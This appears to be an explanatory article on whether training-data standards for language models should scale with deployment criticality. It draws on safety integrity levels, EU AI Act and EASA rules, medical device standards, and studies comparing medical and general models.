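# Should Training Data Standards Scale with How Critical the Deployment Is?

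## What a training data standard is and what makes a deployment critical

A training data standard is a rule about the text developers use to train a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models now work in hospitals, armed forces and regulated industries, and most of them are built on general-purpose models trained on text from across the web. People disagree about whether this is good enough. One position is that a model for work in which mistakes can kill needs more carefully chosen text than a model for everyday chat, so the standard should rise with the stakes. The other is that a strong general model will do if its developers take extra care with later training, testing and safeguards.

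### How a language model comes about

Developers start with a corpus, the body of text the model will learn from. They gather it mostly from the web, remove duplicates and broken pages, and decide how much of each source to use. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the correct token more probable next time. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else that helps with prediction. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but doesn't consistently answer questions or decline some of them, and may follow a question with more questions.

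Post-training teaches the model those habits with far less data. Developers give the model good answers to imitate, train it to prefer the better of two answers, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much of training is pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and timings for every stage. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, was first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. A "midtraining" stage then used about 100 billion tokens of the best of that text plus mathematics, code and question answering. A third stage used another 100 billion tokens, with many long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine. The midtraining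 data already included instructions and worked reasoning, so the line between pretraining and post-training is not sharp, and a rule about "the pretraining corpus" has to specify where the corpus ends. The same base model also became several products, including one that reasons at length before it answers and another that answers directly, so a rule about the corpus applies to all of them.

Developers can also take an existing model and pretrain it further on text from one field or language, which is called continued pretraining. This can take a lot of data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an Indian model that was trained on 1.27 trillion further tokens to improve its Indian languages while keeping its English. That is more than a fifth of the number of tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3.

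The pretraining corpus supplies most of a model's knowledge. Continued pretraining adds to that knowledge and shifts its balance, but it cannot undo the earlier training, even if some of what was learned fades. Post-training mainly changes how the model answers, what it refuses and how carefully it reasons, but it also adds capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

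A hospital that deploys AI deploys more than the model. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, uses *model* to mean the program that training produces and *system* to mean that model together with its user interface, content filters and other components.

### Four kinds of data standard

A **content standard** lists what a training corpus must leave out. China's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires companies that offer generative AI services to the public to sample every source, such as a website or a data supplier, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source, and it must filter whatever it does use. The standard lists 29 kinds of unwanted content, ranging from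 incitement to overthrow the socialist system to invasions of privacy. A content standard reflects its writers' priorities, so a government more worried about terrorism might put recipes for biological weapons at the top of its list.

A **coverage standard** lists what a corpus must contain to suit its use. The EU's AI Act has one for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also account for the place and setting in which people will use the system. For example, a children's hospital in Portugal would presumably want the data to include children's doses and Portuguese drug names.

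Under a **provenance standard**, the developer must know where the data came from and protect it from tampering. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, recommends a signed log of every change to the data that nobody can alter undetected. It also advises organisations that build on someone else's model to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that its training data contained nothing known to be compromised. Some developers already take similar steps. The team behind Metis-1.6, a pair of language models, reports in *Think Twice* (2026) that it sealed its corpus as 806 files, each with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. A hash can show that the text hasn't changed since it was sealed, but not whether it was true or harmless at that time.

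A **documentation standard** requires the developer to be able to show an assessor what the corpus contains, but does not restrict the contents. In the EU, makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary that covers public and private datasets, text scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must also keep technical documentation, and the law already scales the detail required, which should be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", as worded on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes fuller documentation for GPT-NL, a Dutch model, whose developers rated each dataset for risks such as harmful language, personal information and poor quality, and published the ratings with the corpus.

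A content standard against self-harm material would exclude a forum thread in which people discuss how much paracetamol is fatal. A coverage standard for a program that checks drug doses might well include the same thread, because the program has to detect overdoses. A provenance standard would apply regardless of the topic, and would require the developer to name the forum and prove that the copy is intact. A documentation standard would let the developer include or omit the thread, as long as the records are accurate. A call for "better data" in critical uses therefore means little until it is clear which kind of standard is meant, especially since content and coverage standards can conflict.

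### Criticality and misuse potential

*Criticality* is how much harm would follow if the model failed at its function. Suppose a hospital uses an assistant to flag wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations in doctors' medication orders. If it misses one, a patient may die. The same hospital uses another assistant to draft its newsletter, where an error would call for an apology. Suppose also that a company releases a general model that anyone can download for free, and nobody uses it for anything critical.

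Both hospital assistants may share a base model, a building and an employer, but they differ in criticality because they have different functions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes much the same distinction when it regulates medical software. Its guidance on clinical decision support software (FDA, 2026) describes a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, for a clinician to consider. The agency does not intend to enforce its medical device rules against that program, but it keeps oversight of the same program if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not cover administrative software with no part in clinical decisions, which would presumably include the newsletter assistant.

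Criticality is also narrower than risk, because it covers only how severe a harm would be, while risk also covers how likely it is. Better training data might make the medication assistant miss fewer overdoses, but each missed overdose would harm the patient just as much.

*Misuse potential* is how much harm a user could do with the information a model has learned. It ranks the cases differently from criticality. The downloadable model has no criticality, but its misuse potential may be large because anyone can run it unobserved and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The medication assistant has high criticality but low misuse potential, because its users are clinical staff who log in, see a limited interface, and already have access to dangerous drugs and know what they do. The newsletter assistant is low on both. If the hospital built its medication assistant on the downloadable model,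 both concerns would apply to the same corpus for unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one might do nothing for the other or make it worse.

### The case for scaling, and the case against

The argument that data standards should rise with criticality needs five premises:

1. The worse the harm a failure would do, the stronger the evidence needed of how the developer built the system.
2. A corpus chosen for the use gives a more reliable model.
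3. What the developer leaves out of the corpus cannot do harm, and leaving it out does no greater harm.
4. Post-training cannot do the same job.
5. Developers can meet the standard, and assessors can check it, at a bearable cost.

The demand for stronger evidence comes from safety engineering, where "integrity levels" already grade software by the harm its failure would do. Testing alone can't provide enough evidence. If the medication assistant handles 1,000 independent test orders without a mistake, its true error rate could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence, be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At a hospital with 1,000 orders a day, that would mean up to about three errors daily. So an assessor also wants to know how the assistant was built. But this argument alone supports only provenance and documentation standards, because a hospital could have excellent evidence about an ordinary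 web corpus.

The claim about reliability is the one that supports a coverage standard. Hospital orders are full of abbreviations, doses per kilogram and local drug names, and a model that has read many of them should, on this argument, make fewer mistakes with the next one. EU lawmakers reasoned similarly. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* links high-quality data to a high-risk system that "performs as intended and safely". A better average score would not be enough, however, because the model also has to be reliable on rare and odd orders, where a checker is most useful.

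The premise about leaving things out supports a content standard and contains two claims. The first needed the filtering experiments that researchers have since run, even though it seems almost self-evident that a model can't recite text it wasn't trained on. The model might piece the same knowledge together from the remaining data, or a user might paste the missing text into the conversation. The second claim is more doubtful for the medication assistant, judging by the paracetamol thread.

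Even if a tailored corpus is better on both counts, that doesn't justify building one if cheaper post-training gets the same result. This is why the argument for scaling includes the premise about post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian-English model, states that pretraining establishes a core language understanding that later phases "cannot fully replicate". The argument needs the stronger claim that faults from pretraining survive post-training in a form that would cause harm in use.

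Cost is last in the list, but it could defeat the whole argument. Pretraining data strongly affects what a model can do, but experiments with it are expensive, error-prone and slow because testing a change to the corpus means training a model again. The data is also hard to check. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need roughly 30,000 years to read Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens, so any assessor has to rely on samples and automatic classifiers.

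Opponents can accept that worse harm calls for stronger evidence, but they would look for that evidence in the finished system. Under their plan, the hospital takes the strongest general model it can get and post-trains it on past medication orders with pharmacists' corrections. It tests the result on thousands of orders that contain known errors, connects it to a database of drug interactions, and has a pharmacist confirm what it flags. Patients suffer from the errors of this whole arrangement, so that is what the hospital should measure and improve. A model trained on broad data may also handle unforeseen orders better. The hospital can fix faults found in testing within days, without a new pretraining run.

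This is close to what the industry does. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth", layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that no single failure is decisive. China's standard is similar. Its 5 percent limit for the training corpus is the same for every service, but for medical information, psychological counselling, finance and other sensitive uses, the Standardization Administration of China adds protective measures suited to the risk and looks for gross inaccuracy in the output.

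The plan relies heavily on tests to find the failures that matter, and those tests could miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions or one that somebody planted. It also assumes that the safeguards stay attached to the model. They do in the hospital, because the hospital runs the whole system, but users of the downloadable model can remove every filter and retrain the weights. The training data may be the last thing that model's developer controls, even though the model's criticality is nil.

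## How safety rules tie evidence about data to the harm a failure would do

Few safety engineers would dispute that worse harm calls for stronger evidence, which is the first premise of the argument for scaling. It is less clear how much of that evidence training data can supply for a learned system, or whether regulators would accept such evidence for the most dangerous functions.

### Integrity and assurance levels

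IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each higher level divides that limit by ten, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million hours. For a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 4 allows fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands.

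Aviation sets a function's development assurance level by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. For each level, the table gives the highest acceptable frequency of such a failure and the number of objectives that developers must meet under DO-178C, the aviation software standard. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable frequency per flight hour | Software objectives | Of these, checked independently |
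| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew or some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |

The tests also get stricter. At level C they must run every statement in the program, and at level A they must show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome by itself. A fifth level, E, covers functions that don't affect safety and has no objectives.

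Carmakers use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A up to D, under ISO 26262. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe an ASIL as the degree of rigour that a component's risk calls for. The standard highly recommends an independent backup running in parallel at ASIL D, recommends it at C, and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. Besides severity, an ASIL takes into account how often the dangerous situation comes up and whether the driver could still control the car, so it is closer to risk than to criticality. The aviation levels follow severity more closely.

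The numerical targets work best for hardware, which wears out at rates engineers can measure. A software fault is present from the start and causes the same error every time an input triggers it. For software, the standards therefore mostly prescribe methods. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call the underlying idea the safety assurance principle, which holds that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They point out that the principle doesn't involve measuring the error rate. The link between meeting 71 objectives and achieving one failure in a billion hours is engineering judgement, backed by a good record in service.

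### How far testing can go

The case for testing the finished system and ignoring its training data is reasonable. A well-documented system can still be bad, and drug regulators approve medicines largely on trial results, sometimes when nobody fully understands how the drug works.

Showing through testing that a system rarely fails takes many trials. Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate p would pass them all only one time in twenty. That gives n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,000, and if the developer changes the system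 to fix it, the tester strictly speaking has to start the count again.

For the medication assistant, a trial is an order with a dangerous error in it, since those are the only ones it can miss. If one order in 100 has such an error and the hospital handles 1,000 orders a day, it would need more than eight years to collect 30,000 trials. It could collect them sooner by pooling records with other hospitals or having pharmacists write test cases, and the model could probably work through the whole set in a day. Testing to this level is therefore laborious but possible. It would show that the assistant misses fewer than one dangerous order per 24,000 hours (1,000 days), while SIL 1, the lowest safety level, requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours.

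The aviation rates are much harder to demonstrate by testing. Level C takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 test units running day and night would complete in about four months. The same units would need 34 years for level B and more than 3,400 for level A. The objection therefore holds up well for moderate targets but fails for extreme ones, where an assessor has to rely on something besides testing.

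Evidence about development changes what the assessor should believe before testing starts, though it doesn't produce a failure rate either. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system either never fails or fails once in 10,000 trials. An assessor who knows nothing about its development might give the two possibilities even odds. After 30,000 clean trials, the chance that the system is the faulty kind is about 5 percent. If evidence about development had lowered the chance to 1 percent before testing, the same trials would reduce it to about 1 in 2,000. For conventional software, people can justify a low starting figure by reading the code and its design documents. Knowing what is in a corpus probably couldn't justify one nearly as low.

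Testers can also lower the target the assistant has to meet by adding an independent check. Suppose the hospital will tolerate one dangerous order in a million getting through. On its own, the assistant would need 3 million trials without a dangerous error. If a pharmacist independently catches 99 of every 100 errors the assistant misses, the assistant only has to reach one in 10,000, and 30,000 trials are enough. Safety guidance allows for this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, in which backup from conventional components can reduce the burden on the learned one. Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says an AI tool used in an aviation organisation may need no formal qualification if its users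 fully and independently verify its output.

The saving depends on the pharmacist's check being independent of the assistant. Hawkins and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and a pharmacist who has worked with a good assistant for a year may well look less closely. In the opponents' plan for the hospital, the pharmacist only confirms what the assistant flags, so the check doesn't catch errors the assistant misses.

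The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Thirty thousand orders from adult wards would provide little evidence about doses for premature babies. Somebody has to describe the intended use and show that the test data match it, which amounts to a coverage standard for test data, even if there is none for training data.

### Training data in place of a specification

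Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification. Engineers break a safety goal into requirements, write software to meet them, and check each step against the one before. Developers turn to machine learning partly because they can't write the specification. Nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian, for example, so developers give the model thousands of labelled pictures. Salay and colleagues argue that training on examples breaks an assumption of ISO 26262, because a set of examples is always incomplete. Even a representative set may contain few dangerous cases, because these tend to be rare.

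Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in the software part of the standard would still apply to software that lacks a specification or that people cannot interpret. They gave methods the standard highly recommends twice as much weight as those it recommends. Without a specification, about half of each kind of method remains usable if people can interpret the software's workings. With a specification but uninterpretable workings, only 26 percent of verification methods remain usable, compared with 97 percent of testing methods. A language model usually has no full specification and its workings are largely uninterpretable, so the share that applies to it is presumably lower than in either case.

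These figures give some support to people who favour testing, because testing still applies almost in full wherever someone can write down what the system should do. A pharmacist can do this for parts of the medication assistant's job by listing maximum doses and forbidden combinations. Salay and colleagues suggest requiring conventional programming for any function that engineers can fully specify. The hospital could use a language model to read the doctor's abbreviations and an ordinary program to compare the dose with a table. The model would still be critical, because the program would check the wrong dose if the model misread it, but the model's task would be narrower and easier to test.

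For functions that do need learning, they want the standard to require a specification for the training set and a measure of how well the set covers it. When the ASIL is high, however, they write that a larger or better training set is unlikely to reduce the error rate enough by itself, because of the "curse of dimensionality". The number of possible situations multiplies with every feature that can vary. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. A hospital that stocks 1,000 drugs has about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million sets of three, even without counting differences in patients' age or kidney function.

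This judgement dates from 2017, concerns systems such as pedestrian detectors, and is not based on an experiment. Large pretrained models handle unseen combinations far better than the networks of that time did, but the highest safety levels require failure rates too low to measure by testing, so the doubt remains at those levels. Salay and colleagues instead recommend fault tolerance, either by using several recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement exposes a mistake, or by making the learned component choose from a fixed "safety envelope" of actions. The first approach would probably work less well with two language assistants built on the same base model, because they share nearly all their training data and are likely to share some of its mistakes.

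AMLAS has the most developed procedure for the data itself. The team starts from what the component must do to keep the whole system safe and derives requirements for the data under four headings:

- Relevance is how closely the data match the place of use. For a tool that reads X-rays in British hospitals, every image should be representative of those from the machines in use there.
- Completeness is whether the data cover the ways in which conditions vary, such as the whole range of a blood test result.
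- Accuracy mostly concerns labels. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model that looked for eye disease made 30 percent fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of a majority vote.
- Balance is how the examples are distributed. A DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure reported impressive accuracy, but 93.6 percent of its training data came from male patients.

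The team then assembles three separate datasets. Developers use one to build the model and another to test it as they go. Different people gather the third, choosing realistic cases that might break the model, and keep it hidden from the developers. The team logs its decisions, checks the data against the requirements and justifies any gaps.

AMLAS sets strictness through the safety requirements at the start rather than through graded levels. A component that could kill someone gets tighter requirements, and the data must be good enough to meet them. Hawkins and colleagues also state that data alone can't guarantee a safe model. Good data makes one possible, and later stages have to show that the developers produced it. The guidance is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, which is quite different from pretraining on trillions of words.

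### A ceiling on criticality in aviation

Regulators have combined data requirements with assurance levels most directly in aviation. In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning to guide companies seeking approval. Applicants must first define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the component is supposed to work and the range of each. They collect data to match that domain and write down quality requirements, including relevance, accuracy, representativeness, known origin, protection against corruption, and independence between training and test sets. In the terms used here, these are coverage, provenance and documentation standards.

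EASA expects that data requirements could be stricter at higher assurance levels. For example, a critical component would need strictly independent training and test data, whereas a less critical one might be allowed some overlap. So every applicant needs data that suit the use, and a higher level mainly changes how strictly the applicant has to demonstrate that they do.

EASA, the regulator with perhaps the strictest safety tradition, excludes machine learning from the most critical items for now, however good the data. It will initially approve supervised learning, in which people label the examples, only for items below levels A and B, and unsupervised learning, which has no labels, only at level D. Applicants can't use backup elsewhere in the design to argue for a lower level on the learned item. EASA set these limits because there are no accepted ways yet to show compliance with some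 of the harder objectives, such as a bound on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. It intends to revisit the limits as it gains experience.

EASA says it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 to carry the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. In Halldale's trade magazine piece *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal would require training, validation and test data to accurately represent the conditions of use. Organisations would also have to be able to trace the data, keep the sets independent and manage bias. The proposal keeps an initial limit on criticality. It also bans learning during operation, so any update has to go through a documented change process.

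EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not generative AI, which the agency will add later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 EASA published a further draft of the concept paper, and its additions include reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that work with explicit rules). Nobody labels the text in a pretraining corpus, so under the 2024 definitions pretraining looks more like unsupervised learning than supervised. If EASA treated it that way, a language model could be used only at level D, where failures have minor effects.

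### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act covers many more industries but has a coarser scale. A system is either high-risk or not, and the same Article 10 applies to all high-risk systems. The data must suit the system's "intended purpose", so a system that sorts job applications needs different data from one that checks drug doses, but the article is no stricter for the more dangerous of the two.

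Article 10 requires data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and it also covers how the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) manages the data. The provider has to consider where the data came from, how people cleaned and labelled them, what assumptions they reflect, which biases they might contain and which gaps need filling. These rules apply to training, validation and test data. If developing a system involves no model training, they apply only to test data. Several datasets can meet the representativeness requirement together, even if no single one does.

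Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must give companies that build on their models information about the training data, including its type, its origin and how they curated it. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold is a rough measure of capability, not criticality, so a model just above it gets the same treatment whether people use it for newsletters or for medication orders.

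Suppose a company buys such a model, turns it into a medication assistant and sells it to the hospital. Read literally, Article 10 applies to the web text that somebody else used for pretraining. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and pretraining fits nearly all of them. Article 10 has no exemption for training done by a supplier. On the other hand, lawmakers wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models and didn't require representative data in it, which would be odd if they expected web corpora to meet that requirement. Standard Intelligence argues in a compliance guide that the buyer can't satisfy Article 10 at the pretraining level because it can't inspect, audit or reproduce the training data.

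The practical view is right about the buyer's position, but a buyer who can't comply with a rule is still bound by it. The most workable reading is probably that the buyer must meet Article 10 in full for data it controls, such as fine-tuning examples and test orders, and must get whatever information it can about the rest. The Act partly supports this, because it requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. On this reading, the coverage standard applies to the later data and only a documentation standard applies to the pretraining corpus. Until a court or a technical standard settles the question, a cautious provider can't rule out the literal reading.

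*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards for those systems were late. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, reports that the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months respectively and adds that nothing already in force was rolled back. Model makers' documentation duties have applied since August 2025, so until the high-risk rules apply, the EU will have documentation rules for general corpora but no coverage rule in effect for critical uses.

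The Omnibus also makes the high-risk class depend more closely on function. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, tie a "safety component" to the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety or property. A system meant solely to assist users or save time doesn't count, even inside a regulated product. The medication assistant would presumably count as a safety component and the newsletter assistant would not. The European Union also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law already protects people equally well, so Article 10 could apply less fully to medical devices than it now appears to.

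### Medical devices and components of unknown origin

IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, puts software in class A if a failure could cause no injury, class B if it could cause minor injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. Class C requires the most detailed design and verification records. The FDA's distinction between longer-term and 24-hour predictions of heart trouble has a similar effect.

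British and American regulators also agree on the basics of training data. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published ten principles of good machine learning practice, including that datasets should represent the intended patients and that training data should be independent of test data. The regulators didn't attach levels to the principles. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which says that a manufacturer using a pretrained model should specify the dataset used to pretrain it and how it obtained the model. This is a documentation standard, so a manufacturer could comply by describing an ordinary web corpus, if the model's developer is willing to describe it.

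IEC 62304 also has a category, "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), that fits a purchased language model rather well. It includes general software not written for medical devices and software without adequate development records. Manufacturers may use SOUP even in class C devices, but they must state what they need the component to do, track its exact version, review its known faults and control the harm it could cause. Many devices run on commercial operating systems under these terms.

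This precedent helps opponents of special corpora, because it shows that safety engineers accept critical products with parts of poorly documented origin. But it applies only partly to language models. An operating system has a published description of what each function should do, and its known faults can be listed. A language model's faults are tendencies that vary with the wording of the input, so a list of known ones gives less protection. Device makers also usually design the product so that a fault in the operating system can't by itself hurt the patient, whereas in the medication assistant the poorly documented component makes the judgement.

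### Whether a web corpus can represent an operating domain

Most of these rules assume that somebody defines the conditions of use first and then gathers data to match. But developers of a general model collect trillions of words before anyone knows what the model will do. If every sample had to resemble real use, as in the AMLAS example about X-rays, nearly the whole web would fail. Football reports, for example, don't resemble medication orders, but a model probably learns from such text much of the grammar and common sense it needs to understand a doctor's hurried note. A rule that removed this text could easily make the assistant worse.

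It makes more sense to judge whether the corpus as a whole includes enough of the material the assistant will encounter. A web corpus may do quite well, since it probably contains drug leaflets, textbooks, case reports and arguments about doses in many languages. But hospital orders are confidential, so it will have few of the documents that matter most, and its developer is unlikely to know how often it mentions a particular children's dose. AMLAS acknowledges that most practical systems cannot have complete data, and accepts gaps if the team can say where they are and why they are tolerable. Nobody can currently give more than a partial answer for a web corpus. Continued pretraining or fine-tuning on hospital text could fill some of the gaps, and may be a more realistic way to meet a coverage standard than building a new corpus.

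Requirements about the origin of data are easier to meet, at least on paper. EASA's guidance lets an applicant using outside data treat a later stage of the pipeline as the origin, if the applicant explains how the source was managed up to that point. A developer could then start the record at the moment of download, although tampering before that point particularly worries military buyers.

Independence between training and test data may be the hardest requirement to meet, and it affects opponents of data standards as much as supporters. If the 30,000 test orders came from a public collection, the model's pretraining data may have included them and their corrections. A run without errors could then reflect memorization, and the 3/p calculation would no longer apply. The hospital can avoid most of this problem by testing on its own unpublished orders, preferably ones written after the model's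 training ended. For public test sets, it needs the developer to search the training corpus for the test questions or let an assessor do so.

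## Models pretrained on a profession's own text compared with general models

The second premise of the argument for scaling standards is that training a model on text chosen for its intended use makes it more reliable. Reliability includes coping with unfamiliar cases, but researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether professional text makes a model better at ordinary professional work. Medicine has by far the most comparisons. Much of the apparent conflict between their results disappears when studies that change little besides the training text are separated from those that also change the model's size, later training or search tools.

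### Four ways to make a medical model

A developer who wants a medical model can:

- Pretrain a new model on medical text alone. BioMedLM learned only from biomedical text, such as the abstracts and articles in PubMed, a database of medical research.
- Pretrain a new model on a mixture of medical and general text. The developers of GatorTron combined Wikipedia, PubMed and hospital notes.
- Continue the pretraining of a general model on medical text. Meditron is Llama 2, a general model from Meta, with further pretraining on PubMed articles and clinical guidelines.
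- Keep the general model's pretraining as it is, and either fine-tune the model on examples of the task or add retrieval, a search tool that fetches relevant documents while the model answers.

Opponents of special corpora propose fine-tuning and retrieval for the hospital. The usual case for excluding general text concerns small models. Kerner (2024), in *Domain-Specific Pretraining of Language Models*, argues that a small model has limited room for knowledge, so one trained without text about poems or music can learn more medicine. This works only if enough medical text remains to teach the model ordinary language as well.

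### How large a model medical text can support

In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a rule of thumb for roughly how much text a model needs. For a fixed amount of computing, a model learns best with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter (another word for weight). Dividing the number of tokens in a corpus by 20 therefore gives the approximate number of parameters it can support.

MIMIC, a widely used collection of hospital notes that researchers can get access to, contains about 1.2 billion words, or 2 billion tokens, according to Lehman and colleagues (2023) in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A large hospital system can have more text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*,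 had 80 billion tokens of patient records from NYU Langone Health in New York, enough for 4 billion parameters. A model the size of the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, would need 640 billion tokens, eight times as many.

Text from medication orders themselves is even scarcer. If each of the hospital's 1,000 daily orders is 40 tokens long, ten years of orders would come to 146 million tokens, enough to train a model with about 7 million parameters. A model that small would probably struggle to interpret a doctor's hurried note, let alone explain why a dose looks wrong.

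If anything, the rule overestimates how large a model a given amount of text can support. Developers now train on much more text than it calls for, partly because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one trained on less. Olmo 3 was trained on about 172 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the NYU records would support fewer than 500 million parameters.

Developers can repeat scarce clinical text or add general text to it. Lehman and colleagues made about 20 passes over the MIMIC notes in training, although a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Jiang and colleagues added 627 billion tokens from the internet, so patient records made up only about 11 percent of their corpus. A hospital that wants a large model has to do something similar or start from somebody else's general model. The useful question is therefore what medical text adds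 to a general corpus, since developers rarely choose between the two in practice.

### Medical models against general models of the same size

In one of the cleaner tests, Lehman and colleagues trained some versions of T5, a family of general models from Google, on MIMIC notes instead of the usual web text. They then fine-tuned every version on three tasks: deciding whether a statement follows from a clinical note, answering questions about radiology reports, and finding follow-up instructions in discharge summaries. The scores below are out of 100 and measure accuracy for the first task and F1 for the other two. F1 combines the share of the right material that a model finds with the share of its findings that are right.

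| Parameters | Pretraining text | Inference from notes | Radiology questions | Follow-up instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 220 million | General | 81.8 | 66.2 | 59.4 |
| 220 million | General, then hospital notes | 85.2 | 68.9 | 60.5 |
| 220 million | Hospital notes only | 85.5 | 71.0 | 65.2 |
| 770 million | General | 84.9 | 70.0 | 62.9 |
| 770 million | Hospital notes only | 87.2 | 74.5 | 66.3 |
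| 3 billion | General | 86.9 | 72.9 | 64.0 |

Models pretrained on hospital notes outperformed general models of the same size in every comparison, and the 770-million-parameter clinical model slightly outperformed a general model about four times as large. One reason for caution is that all three tasks use notes from MIMIC, the collection the clinical models were trained on. A hospital that pretrained a model on its own notes would have the same advantage, but one that bought a model from elsewhere might not.

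Lehman and colleagues also found that fine-tuned clinical models with 345 million parameters beat GPT-3, a general model with 175 billion. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned and was given only instructions and examples in its prompt, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the pretraining corpus.

General models then improved quickly. GPT-4 reached 90.2 percent on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, with an elaborate prompting method and no special medical pretraining, according to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024). Meanwhile, developers kept releasing medical versions of each new open model, usually claiming better exam scores.

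Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) checked those claims in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing each of seven medical models with the general model it was built from, which had the same size and architecture. Both models in each pair answered questions from 13 datasets, including licensing exams and questions about research abstracts. Because a question's layout can noticeably shift a model's score, the team chose the best of up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples for each model separately. To account for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

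With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did better than its base model in 12.1 percent of comparisons and worse in 38.2 percent. The other 49.8 percent were statistical ties. If the extra training had made no difference, the medical model would still have won about 2.5 percent of comparisons by chance, so the training did help in some cases, but it hurt about three times as often. Only one medical model, BioMistral, improved consistently, and both it and its base model were rather weak.

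The results depended heavily on the method. When Jeong and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and did not account for chance, the medical models looked better than they were. This may partly explain the opposite result in *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), where medical models beat Llama 2 models of the same size on every reasoning dataset. Both studies compared Clinical-Camel with the largest Llama 2, and Jeong and colleagues found no consistent gain for Clinical-Camel.

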